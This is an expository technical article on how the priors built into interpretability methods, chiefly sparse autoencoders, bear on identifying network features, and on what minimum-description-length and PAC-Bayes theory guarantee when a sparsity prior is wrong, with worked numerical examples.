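# Interpretability Priors and Wrong Sparsity Assumptions: Guarantees and Failures

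## How networks are decomposed, and why a prior is needed

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Researchers look for the internal variables that produce an output, and they test a proposed explanation by changing those variables and observing the effect. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. A single entry in that list (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

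Researchers use decomposition methods to split a network's activations, or the weights that produce them, into simpler parts. Every such method assumes something about the parts, for instance that only a few of them are active on any one input. A method may recover the parts the network really uses if its assumption holds, but it still returns an answer when the assumption is false, and that answer may look just as tidy. Researchers in data compression, statistical learning theory and signal recovery have studied in different ways how much harm a false assumption does.

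In the broad sense that covers all of these fields, a prior is a method's preference among explanations, fixed before the method is applied to the data. It can be a probability, a penalty or a hard constraint.

### Features, directions and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models a network as representing features of its input by directions in activation space. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the activation is x = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. This can be written as x = Df, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions and the vector f contains the feature values. A feature may be a complicated function of the text or image, but the activation has to be a linear function of the feature values.

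A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must represent some of them in overlapping directions. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

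Features that overlap interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable when the features are sparse, meaning rarely on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. This scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on independently with probability p, reading the sign of h recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at p = 0.01, whereas the best linear reader recovers half, however rare the features are.

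A neuron that responds to several features is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units. In the form that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, it has two steps:

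z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b′

The encoder matrix W and the function σ turn the activation x into a longer vector z, whose entries are the latents. The decoder multiplies z by D, and b and b′ are learned offsets. The columns of D form the dictionary, the set of directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations. From here on, D refers to this learned matrix. Its columns may not match the network's own feature directions, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature.

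The classic version uses a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and trains on the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a chosen strength λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents active on one input. Raising λ lowers L0 and usually worsens reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, the designer chooses k, and σ keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so L0 cannot exceed k. Either way, the designer has to choose a sparsity level, and a bad choice can mix features together or throw information away.

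### Why reconstruction cannot fix the parts

Suppose that a dictionary D and feature values f rebuild the activations perfectly. For any invertible matrix R,

Df = (DR)(R⁻¹f)

so the dictionary DR with the values R⁻¹f rebuilds them perfectly too. Elhage and colleagues use the same move on a network's own weights: apply a transformation M to the word embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, and the network computes exactly what it did before, in different coordinates.

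One might hope that statistics would settle the matter, since the true features may be independent of one another and a scrambled set may not. A two-dimensional example shows how that hope can fail. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables and let the activation be x = (f₁, f₂). Now turn the axes by 45° and define

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2

Both g₁ and g₂ have mean zero and variance one. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of f₂ and f₁, which is zero. Since g₁ and g₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so they are independent standard Gaussians, just like f₁ and f₂. Someone who sees only x can describe the layer with either pair, and no amount of data will support one pair over the other. Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that every rotation of a standard Gaussian vector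 leaves its distribution unchanged, so the same ambiguity arises at any angle, not just 45°.

The example depends on the components having equal variances and being Gaussian. If the variances are unequal and the true directions are perpendicular, the data form an ellipse whose axes give those directions, as *σ-PCA* (2023) explains. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that classical independent component analysis recovers independent non-Gaussian components from linear mixtures, up to their order, sign and scale. But this method assumes as many components as observed variables, and superposition breaks that assumption.

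Superposition also adds ambiguity, because the feature values can remain uncertain even when the dictionary is known. Shi and colleagues analyse three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. These directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the activation. For example, the values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse SAE encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

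*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on a benchmark with known features, using a solution that has almost no reconstruction loss but whose learned directions match none of the four true ones. In an approximation that suits very sparse features, the paper's condition for zero loss is one vector equation per feature. These equations can have many solutions when there are more latents than features.

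### The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues

The best-known general statement of this difficulty comes from research on disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps turn z into new factors ẑ with exactly the same distribution, where every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. A generator that runs on ẑ can produce exactly the same data as the original. It is therefore impossible to determine from the data alone whether z or ẑ produced them, and a method that separates the factors in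 z perfectly will completely mix those in ẑ.

Rotating Gaussian data is the simplest such map, and it extends to other distributions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes an older construction that transforms the data to be Gaussian, rotates it, and then reverses the transformation.

Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem only for independent factors, though they expect it to extend further, and it applies only to methods that must work for arbitrary generators. They conclude that disentanglement needs matching assumptions about the method and the data, not that it is hopeless in practice. An SAE already makes one such assumption by using a linear decoder, which rules out most of the strange generators in the proof but not the rotated Gaussian.

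The same authors then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without access to the true factors. The models were variational autoencoders, so the numbers do not apply to SAEs. SAEs still have the same selection problem, because nobody has a list of the true features of a language model either.

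### A penalty is a prior

The sparsity penalty is the SAE's way of choosing among explanations that fit equally well. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make its role explicit with Bayes' rule. The most probable latents given an activation are those that minimise

−log P(x | z) − log P(z)

If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian, the first term is the squared error, up to scale and a constant. The penalty λR(z) replaces the second term, which amounts to assuming a prior proportional to exp(−λR(z)). With the L1 penalty, this prior is a product of Laplace distributions, one per latent, each proportional to exp(−λ|zⱼ|) and sharply peaked at zero. A ReLU removes the negative half of each, leaving an exponential distribution. TopK corresponds to a prior that gives zero probability to any code with more than k active latents.

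Whether a penalty can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones depends on its shape. For example, the activation (3, 0) has the code (3, 0) in the original axes and about (2.12, −2.12) in axes turned by 45°. A penalty on the sum of squares, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, is 9 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty is 3 in the original axes and 4.24 in the turned ones, so it favours the original axes for data in which one feature is active at a time.

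With the Gaussian features of the earlier example, however, even the L1 penalty cannot identify the right angle, because its average value is 2√(2/π), or about 1.6, at every angle. On a finite sample the averages would differ slightly, and training would settle on whichever angle happened to have the lowest average. A sparsity prior can find sparse structure that exists, but it still yields a dictionary when there is none.

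### Sparsity, low rank and hierarchy

Sparsity is the best understood of the three structural assumptions in current use. In its favour, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE in the limit where almost every feature is almost always off. The proof also requires that the SAE has enough latents and that no two feature directions have positive overlap.

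The low-rank assumption applies to matrices and matters most for methods that split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction of its input and produces output in a single direction, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. Assuming low rank limits how complicated each component can be, but it does not determine the individual pieces, because a low-rank product UVᵀ also equals (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix R.

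Hierarchy is the assumption that features come in levels, with general ones above specific ones. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, argue that networks organise information this way. They observe that a larger SAE often splits one "scientist" latent into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They also warn that dictionary size is a cutoff imposed by the tool and need not match any level of detail in the network. Matryoshka SAEs address this by training nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself before larger groups add detail. It is not yet clear what counts as a meaningful feature hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found no agreed requirements and had to derive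 their own.

### What a guarantee could protect

A theorem that limits the damage from a bad prior could limit damage to any of four things, which are easy to confuse. Code length is the number of bits needed to transmit the data under a given code, which equals minus the logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the code assigns to the data. Prediction is measured by the error on future cases, and reconstruction by the distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. Identification means recovering the true parts, except for harmless differences in order, sign or scale.

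The rotated Gaussian shows that identification is distinct from the other three. Both descriptions assign the same probability to every activation, so they have equal code lengths and make equal predictions, and both reconstruct without error. But at most one of them identifies the features the network uses. In grading claims about features, Shi and colleagues similarly hold that being able to read a feature's value does not establish that one has found its direction.

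Identification is also the hardest of the four to check. Nelson and colleagues instead test whether independently trained SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and the same latents, which anyone can check. They note that a method that fails this test cannot be recovering the truth reliably. Passing proves less, since two runs with the same wrong prior can produce the same wrong answer.

An assumption fails gracefully if, when it is false, the harm is bounded, grows smoothly with how wrong the assumption is, and shows up in something measurable. Suppose an SAE that allows only one active latent is applied to an activation (3, ε) made of two perpendicular features. If the dictionary contains the two true directions, dropping the smaller feature adds ε² to the squared error. This failure is graceful because the added error starts at zero, grows smoothly with ε, and appears in the loss. A dictionary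 rotated to the wrong angle on Gaussian data fails the last condition, because no loss that depends only on the data's distribution will reveal the mistake.

The outcome also depends on whether the method has a wrong prior, which gives little weight to the best available explanation, or a wrong model, which includes no correct explanation. Suppose the true values in the 120° example are (2, 1, 1). An L1 penalty with λ = 1 gives them a penalty of 4, against 1 for the rival (1, 0, 0), so the prior makes the rival about 20 times as probable. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of how well the two explanations fit the data. Both fit perfectly here, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 however precisely anyone measures the activation. When explanations predict different data, the evidence accumulates with each observation and eventually outweighs any fixed prior odds. A wrong prior can therefore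 do little harm to prediction and code length but still prevent the method from identifying the true values.

A TopK SAE with k = 2 is a wrong model for the same example, because it allows at most two active values and (2, 1, 1) has three. A model can also be wrong because the features do not have the assumed form. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For those features, no choice of λ or k makes one latent per feature a correct description.

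## Description length and luckiness: what a wrong prior costs in bits

When a prior gives the best explanation too little weight, the extra code length has a limit that we can calculate in advance. The calculation comes from the theory of minimum description length (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Its central idea, as Grünwald and Roos summarise it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), is that the best explanation of a data set is the one that describes it most briefly. Grünwald stresses in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) that the theory makes sense whether or not any of the available explanations is true. Its basic bounds therefore need no assumption about where the data came from.

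### Codes as probabilities

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a code that turns each possible message into a string of zeros and ones, called a codeword. The receiver has to know where a codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Such a code cannot make every message short. If message a has a codeword of L(a) bits, the Kraft inequality requires the sum of 2^(−L(a)) over all messages to be at most 1. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so adding a fourth message requires lengthening at least one of them.

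The numbers 2^(−L(a)) therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, for any probability distribution p, there is a code that uses about −log p(a) bits for message a, where logarithms are to base 2. Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding up adds less than one bit to the whole message, and the theory usually ignores it. Choosing a code thus amounts to choosing a probability distribution, and giving one message a shorter codeword leaves less probability for the others.

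A code for a whole sequence is also a way of predicting it one item at a time. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of each item given the earlier ones, so its code length is the sum of −log p(next item | earlier items) over all items. Each term in this sum is the log loss of one prediction, so any bound on code length is also a bound on total log loss.

### The two-part code and the Bayesian mixture

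A prior over a finite or countable set of explanations θ gives them weights w(θ) that sum to 1. Each explanation assigns a probability p_θ(x) to every possible data sequence x. In a two-part code, the sender first names an explanation, which takes −log w(θ) bits, and then sends the data using that explanation's code, which takes −log p_θ(x) bits. The sender picks the θ with the smallest total.

This is slightly wasteful, because the same data have a separate codeword for every θ the sender might have named. The Bayesian mixture avoids the waste by adding up the probabilities:

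p_w(x) = Σ w(θ) p_θ(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Hence p_w(x) ≥ w(θ)p_θ(x), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log p_w(x) ≤ −log p_θ(x) − log w(θ)

For every data sequence, the mixture's code length exceeds that of any explanation θ by at most −log w(θ). Regret is the extra code length compared with θ̂, the best explanation chosen in hindsight, so the mixture's regret is at most −log w(θ̂).

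Grünwald's talk for philosophers, *Lucky Ockham*, illustrates the bound with two weather forecasters who each give a probability of rain every day. Someone who knows nothing about weather can mix their forecasts with equal starting weights, and the mixture's total log loss will exceed the better forecaster's by at most one bit, however many days pass. With starting weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the excess is at most 0.015 bits if the favoured forecaster turns out better and 6.6 bits if the other one does. Total losses usually grow in proportion to the number of days, so even 6.6 bits soon becomes a small fraction of the total.

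No prior can give most explanations short descriptions. If there are 1,024 explanations, equal weights give each one a description length of 10 bits. Under any prior, at most 32 can have a length of 5 bits or fewer, because each of those needs a weight of at least 1/32. If a hard constraint assigns the right explanation zero weight, its −log w(θ) is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

When a model's parameters can take any value in a range, such as the probability that a latent is active, the prior is a density and the mixture is an integral. For well-behaved models with k parameters and n observations, Grünwald and Roos give the regret as (k/2) log n plus terms that do not grow with n. One of these terms is −log w(θ̂), where w(θ̂) is the prior density at the best-fitting value. Making that density 1,000 times lower adds about 10 bits, whether there are ten thousand observations or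 a billion. This approximation requires the density to be positive and continuous, and the best-fitting value to stay away from the edge of the range.

### Normalized maximum likelihood

The mixture's regret depends on which explanation turns out best. A more cautious designer might look for the code that minimizes the largest regret over all possible data. Shtarkov solved this minimax problem in 1987. His solution starts with the probability that each sequence x has under the explanation that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because different sequences have different best-fitting explanations, so the solution divides each probability by their sum. The result is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution.

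*Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) points out that NML has the same regret on every sequence, equal to the logarithm of that sum. This makes it optimal, because any other distribution also has to sum to 1, so it must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does and have larger regret on that sequence.

NML treats all explanations alike. The general version lets the designer favour some of them through a luckiness function v(θ), which assigns each explanation a nonnegative weight:

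p_v(x) = max_θ [p_θ(x)v(θ)] / Σ_y max_θ [p_θ(y)v(θ)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible data sequences y. For a set of explanations M, the logarithm of this sum is the complexity comp(M;v). The weights v(θ) do not have to sum to 1, but the complexity has to be finite. Multiplying v by a constant leaves the fraction unchanged, because the constant cancels.

The code length of x under this distribution is

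comp(M;v) + min_θ [−log p_θ(x) − log v(θ)]

The minimum can be no larger than the value at the best-fitting explanation θ̂. Subtracting −log p_θ̂(x), the code length under θ̂, gives a bound on ordinary regret:

regret ≤ comp(M;v) − log v(θ̂)

This has the same form as the mixture bound, except that comp(M;v) is a fixed term for the whole set of explanations, while −log v(θ̂) depends on how well the designer's preference suits the data.

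With a luckiness function, the code solves an adjusted minimax problem. It minimises the worst case, over all x, of

−log q(x) + log max_θ [p_θ(x)v(θ)]

where q is any candidate distribution. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) calls this quantity the tilted regret and notes that no other code does as well in the worst case. If v is itself a probability distribution, one can average over explanations with weights v instead of taking the worst case. The best code is then the Bayesian mixture with those weights, as *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) explains.

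A tiny example shows the trade. Record whether one latent is on (1) or off (0) for two inputs, and let θ be the probability that it is on for each input. The pattern 00 has probability 1 under its best θ, and so does 11, while 01 and 10 each have probability 1/4. These sum to 2.5, so NML with a constant v has a regret of log 2.5, or 1.32 bits, on every pattern. Now let v(θ) = 2^(−2θ), which falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 1/4 at θ = 1. The complexity drops to 0.61 bits, and the regrets spread out:

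| Pattern | Best θ | Regret, constant v | Regret, v = 2^(−2θ) | Bound for v = 2^(−2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 01 or 10 | 1/2 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.61 | 2.61 |

The luckiness function saves 0.71 bits if the latent stays off and costs an extra 1.29 bits if it is always on.

A constant v is impossible in some models. One example is a single number x drawn from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1. The best-fitting mean is x itself, so the maximised density is the same for every x and its integral is infinite. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) introduces luckiness functions to handle such cases. With v(μ) = exp(−μ²/2), for example, the complexity is 0.5 bits and the regret is 0.5 + 0.36x² bits, which is 0.5 bits at x = 0 and 9.5 bits at x = 5. The regret has no upper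 bound over all x, but it is finite for each x and rises smoothly as x moves away from 0, where v peaks.

The obvious alternative is to allow only means in a limited range. The luckiness function is then 1 inside the range and 0 outside, so the bound is infinite whenever the best-fitting mean falls outside. The 2017 paper on multivariate normal distributions argues that no range chosen before seeing the data is certain to suit them.

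### Luckiness as a choice of where to do well

Grünwald, in *Follow-up on Cherkassky's Comments*, traces the idea of luckiness to the statistician Jack Kiefer, who argued in 1977 for drawing stronger conclusions when the data happen to point clearly to one hypothesis. He credits Robert Williamson with the word's wider use. Williamson co-wrote the learning theory paper *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998).

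In that framework, a luckiness function scores a hypothesis on the training sample. If a hypothesis scores high, and few distinct hypotheses could score as high on a sample twice the size, the bound on its future error is tight. For instance, a linear classifier is lucky when a wide gap separates its boundary from the nearest training example. *Algorithmic Luckiness* (Herbrich and Williamson, 2002) also makes the score depend on the learning algorithm, so the bound has to count only the hypotheses the algorithm could have learned from reshuffled data.

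These authors were bounding errors on future cases, while De Rooij and Grünwald (2011), in *Luckiness and Regret in Minimum Description Length Inference*, apply the word "luckiness" to code length. They argue that a good code performs well in the worst case over all data sets and even better when the data turn out to be simple, without its designer having to assume simplicity in advance.

A luckiness function can have the same formula as a Bayesian prior without committing its user to the same beliefs. Grünwald and Roos treat the L1 penalty in regression as a luckiness function that decreases exponentially with the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the shape of the Laplace prior. A Bayesian who puts high prior probability on sparse explanations considers them likely to be true, or at least expects the best predictions from acting as if they were. Someone using a luckiness function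 may favour sparse explanations in the hope that a few variables will already predict reasonably well, even if they are almost certain that a dense explanation will do better once there is enough data. In his talk, Grünwald adds that one may give an explanation little weight simply because it would not be useful. An interpretability researcher could thus favour sparse explanations because people can read them, without believing that the network is sparse.

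In a comment on Grünwald's blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* (2007), someone named Radford rejected this distinction, objecting that choosing a code is subjective and that he could see no basis for the choice other than prior beliefs. Another commenter replied with a passage from the statistician Leonard Savage, himself a defender of personal probability. Savage imagines being urged to abandon a minimax choice f, whose greatest possible loss is L*, for an option that looks better on average. He answers that "the most I can lose if I adopt f is L*", while the other option may lose many times as much. Savage found this persuasive only when L* is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. The reply is good where it applies, but someone still has to make a subjective choice of v whenever a constant v is impossible or unattractive, and Grünwald accepts this.

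He calls the result "objective subjectivity". The preference is personal, but the guarantee holds even when the preference doesn't suit the data, though it weakens as the mismatch grows. Corey, a commenter on his follow-up post, gave a small example using confidence intervals for a Gaussian mean. Given one observation x with variance 1, the usual 95% interval is 3.92 wide. An interval designed to be narrower when x is near zero is 3.36 wide at x = 0 and 4.24 wide at x = 4. Both procedures cover the true mean 95% of the time, whatever that mean is.

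### The average cost of a wrong prior

The bounds so far hold for each data sequence separately. A different bound applies if the explanation θ really is a random draw from some true prior w*, and the method assumes w instead. The ideal code would be the mixture based on w*. The average number of extra bits from using w is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two mixtures, KL(p_w*‖p_w), where

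KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

To bound this, consider θ and the data together. Both priors agree on how the data depend on θ, so the divergence between the two joint distributions is just KL(w*‖w). The chain rule for KL divergence splits the same quantity in another way:

KL(w*‖w) = KL(p_w*‖p_w) + average KL between the posteriors

The posteriors are the two distributions over θ given the data. Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so a wrong prior adds at most KL(w*‖w) bits on average.

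Jeon and Van Roy (2024) apply this idea in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* to an ideal Bayesian learner that makes T predictions. If both priors give positive probability to the same explanations, the wrong prior adds at most KL(w*‖w)/T to their bound on the average log-loss error. One of their cases is a linear regression whose prior has the wrong mean. If a single coefficient is drawn from a standard Gaussian but the prior assumes a mean of 3 instead of 0, the divergence is 6.5 bits, or 0.0065 bits per prediction over 1,000 predictions.

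The condition on the two priors matters when the learner's prior fixes one relevant coefficient at zero, a case Jeon and Van Roy also consider. The divergence is then infinite, and their bound for this case includes an error per prediction that does not shrink with more data.

The average number of extra bits can also be small when some explanations need many more. Suppose one explanation has a true probability of one in a thousand and an assumed probability of one in a million. If that explanation is right, encoding it takes about 20 bits instead of 10. But this happens so rarely that the divergence is less than 0.01 bits, provided the other probabilities are scaled proportionally so that each distribution sums to one. For interpretability, the worst-case bound is often more relevant, since nobody knows the true distribution of explanations for a language model.

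### Which of 1,000 latents are active?

We can also measure an SAE's sparsity assumption in bits. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents and the sender must transmit which ones are active on one input. A fixed prior gives each latent an independent 1% probability of being active. Encoding an active latent then takes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits, and encoding an inactive one takes −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. With 10 active latents, the total is 66.4 + 14.4, or about 81 bits. With 500 active, it is about 3,329 bits.

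The alternative is a code that Grünwald and Roos describe for choosing variables in a regression. It first sends the number of active latents, k, treating all 1,001 possibilities from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. This takes log 1,001, or about 10 bits. It then sends which subset of that size is active, treating all subsets of size k as equally likely:

| Active latents | Fixed 1% prior | Count, then subset |
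|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 bits | 88 bits |
| 50 | 346 bits | 292 bits |
| 100 | 677 bits | 474 bits |
| 500 | 3,329 bits | 1,005 bits |

Using one bit per latent, with no sparsity assumption, always takes 1,000 bits. When 500 latents are active, the count code takes only 5 bits more than that, while the fixed prior's code is more than three times as long. The fixed prior's code is shorter than the count code only when between 2 and 20 latents are active, and then by at most 7 bits.

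The count code still gives sparse patterns shorter codes, because there are far fewer subsets of size 10 than of size 500, but it does not fix a level of sparsity in advance. It is identical to a Bayesian mixture over all activation rates from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior. Its regret relative to the best single rate chosen in hindsight is never more than 10 bits.

Someone who strongly expects 1% can do better still by mixing the two codes with equal weights. This adds at most one bit to the shorter of the two, by the mixture bound, so 10 active latents take at most 82 bits and 500 take at most 1,006. Grünwald recommends the general strategy in his talk. Giving special treatment to a simple subset of explanations does much better if the subset suits the data and hardly worse otherwise.

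The total number of extra bits also depends on how often they are sent. If the sender transmits a new count for each of a million inputs with 10 active latents, the 7 extra bits become 7 million. If all the inputs share roughly the same activation rate, the sender can choose one rate from a list of 1,001 and announce it once, using 10 bits in total. A fixed rate that is badly wrong also adds many bits, because its error recurs on every input.

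Small errors in the rate add little to the code length, and the waste increases gradually with the size of the error. If each latent is active 2% of the time, the fixed 1% prior wastes an average of 5.6 bits per input. It wastes 60 bits at 5% and 2,329 at 50%.

### A short code for the wrong parts

None of these calculations depends on what the latents are. The receiver learns which of the 1,000 were active, and this would take the same number of bits if the latents matched nothing in the network.

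The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence between the true and assumed priors into extra code length and remaining error in the posterior. In the rotated Gaussian from the previous section, no data can favour a dictionary at 0° over one at 45°. Suppose that each is the network's own dictionary with probability one half, but the assumed prior gives 99% to the first. The divergence is 2.33 bits. None of it lengthens the code, so all 2.33 bits remain as error about which dictionary is right.

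If the two dictionaries predicted different data, the extra code length would approach the full 2.33 bits as evidence accumulated. The wrong priors that add nothing to code length are therefore the ones that data cannot correct. A separate problem is that both Bayesian and MDL methods may fail to settle on even a good approximation when no available explanation is correct, as Grünwald notes in a 2007 post.

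In his foreword to Grünwald's book, Rissanen describes the aim of MDL as finding a good explanation of the data, and he expressly gives up the goal of estimating a true mechanism behind them. A researcher who chooses an SAE by its description length may therefore get latents that explain the activations well in Rissanen's sense but match none of the network's features.

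## PAC-Bayes bounds: what a wrong prior costs in prediction error

A short code describes data that someone already has, but a predictor that fits those data well may still predict new cases badly. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give an upper limit on the error on new cases. They use a prior that, like a luckiness function, may express only a preference. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester proved the first of these bounds in the late 1990s.

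### The bound

Suppose each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk R(h) of a predictor h is its average loss over all the cases that might arise. We can't observe the risk, but we can observe the empirical risk r(h), which is the average loss of h on a sample of n cases.

Before seeing the sample, choose a distribution P over predictors, the prior. After seeing it, choose another distribution Q in any way at all. PAC-Bayes theory calls Q the posterior, though it need not come from Bayes' rule. Let R(Q) and r(Q) be the average risk and average empirical risk of a predictor drawn at random from Q. In the form that Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, gives, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every Q satisfies

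R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

This section uses natural logarithms, so the KL divergence is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, KL(Q‖P) is −ln P(h), the description length of h under the prior.

### Why the prior need not be true

The proof takes two steps, and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves a close relative of the theorem by the same route. The first step is a change of measure. For any bounded function g of the predictor,

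average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^g under P)

The inequality holds because the right side minus the left side equals the KL divergence from Q to the distribution proportional to P(h)e^{g(h)}, and a KL divergence is never negative. If g(h) = 2n(R(h) − r(h))², the left side is at least 2n(R(Q) − r(Q))², because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

The second step, concentration, bounds the last term. For one predictor fixed in advance, r(h) is an average of n independent losses and is usually close to R(h). Andreas Maurer showed that e^g(h), averaged over all possible samples, is at most 2√n. This holds for every h, so it also holds after averaging over any P. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^g under P is at most 2√n/δ. Substituting this into the first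 inequality and taking the square root gives the theorem.

The proof uses P only to weight an average, without assuming that P generated anything or favours good predictors. The bound therefore holds even when the prior is wrong, though it may be loose.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3, and the bound allows these gaps between risk and empirical risk:

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Gap |
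|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.054 |
| 500 | 0.159 |
| 5,000 | 0.500 |

Making the prior weight of a predictor 1,000 times smaller adds 6.9 nats to the KL term, which raises a gap of 0.054 to 0.057. But it is easy to choose a much worse prior. Alquier considers a small network that sorts 100 × 100 pixel images into two classes, with 100 hidden units and every weight either +1 or −1. A uniform prior over its 2^1,000,100 possible settings gives each one a KL of about 693,000 nats. With 10,000 images the gap is 5.9, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. With a million images the gap is still 0.59, which is larger than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

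### When a wrong prior makes predictions worse

A loose bound can be far above the actual error of an excellent predictor. A wrong prior harms prediction when a method uses it to choose Q. The standard example is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each predictor in proportion to P(h)e^(−t·r(h)), where t is fixed in advance and controls how strongly the data affect the weights.

Alquier shows that, averaged over samples, the risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most

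R(h) + t/(8n) − ln P(h)/t

for every predictor h. With n = 10,000 and t = 2,000, the excess over a predictor with −ln P(h) = 50 is at most 0.05. If the best predictor has −ln P(h) = 500 instead, the limit rises to 0.275. The cost of the wrong prior grows steadily with the missing nats, and more data (with a larger t) brings it down.

Spreading the prior out helps. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, give an example with 500 cases and δ = 0.05. One prior puts all its weight on a predictor with 10% training error. Another splits its weight evenly between a perfect predictor and one that is wrong half the time, so its average training error is 25%. A bound due to Olivier Catoni limits prediction error to 15.5% with the first prior and 6.2% with the second. The second prior gives a tighter bound despite its higher average error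 because the data can move its weight to the perfect predictor.

### What must still hold

The theorem holds even if the prior is false, but it has three other requirements. One is that the sample cases must be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the new cases. Activations from neighbouring words in a document are not independent. If 10,000 activations come from 100 independent documents, the safe choice is to set n = 100 and treat each document's average loss as one observation. A KL of 50 then allows a gap of 0.53, instead of 0.054 with n = 10,000.

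The prior also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Otherwise one could set P equal to Q after training, report a KL divergence of zero, and wrongly conclude that a network with memorised training data would do almost as well on new cases.

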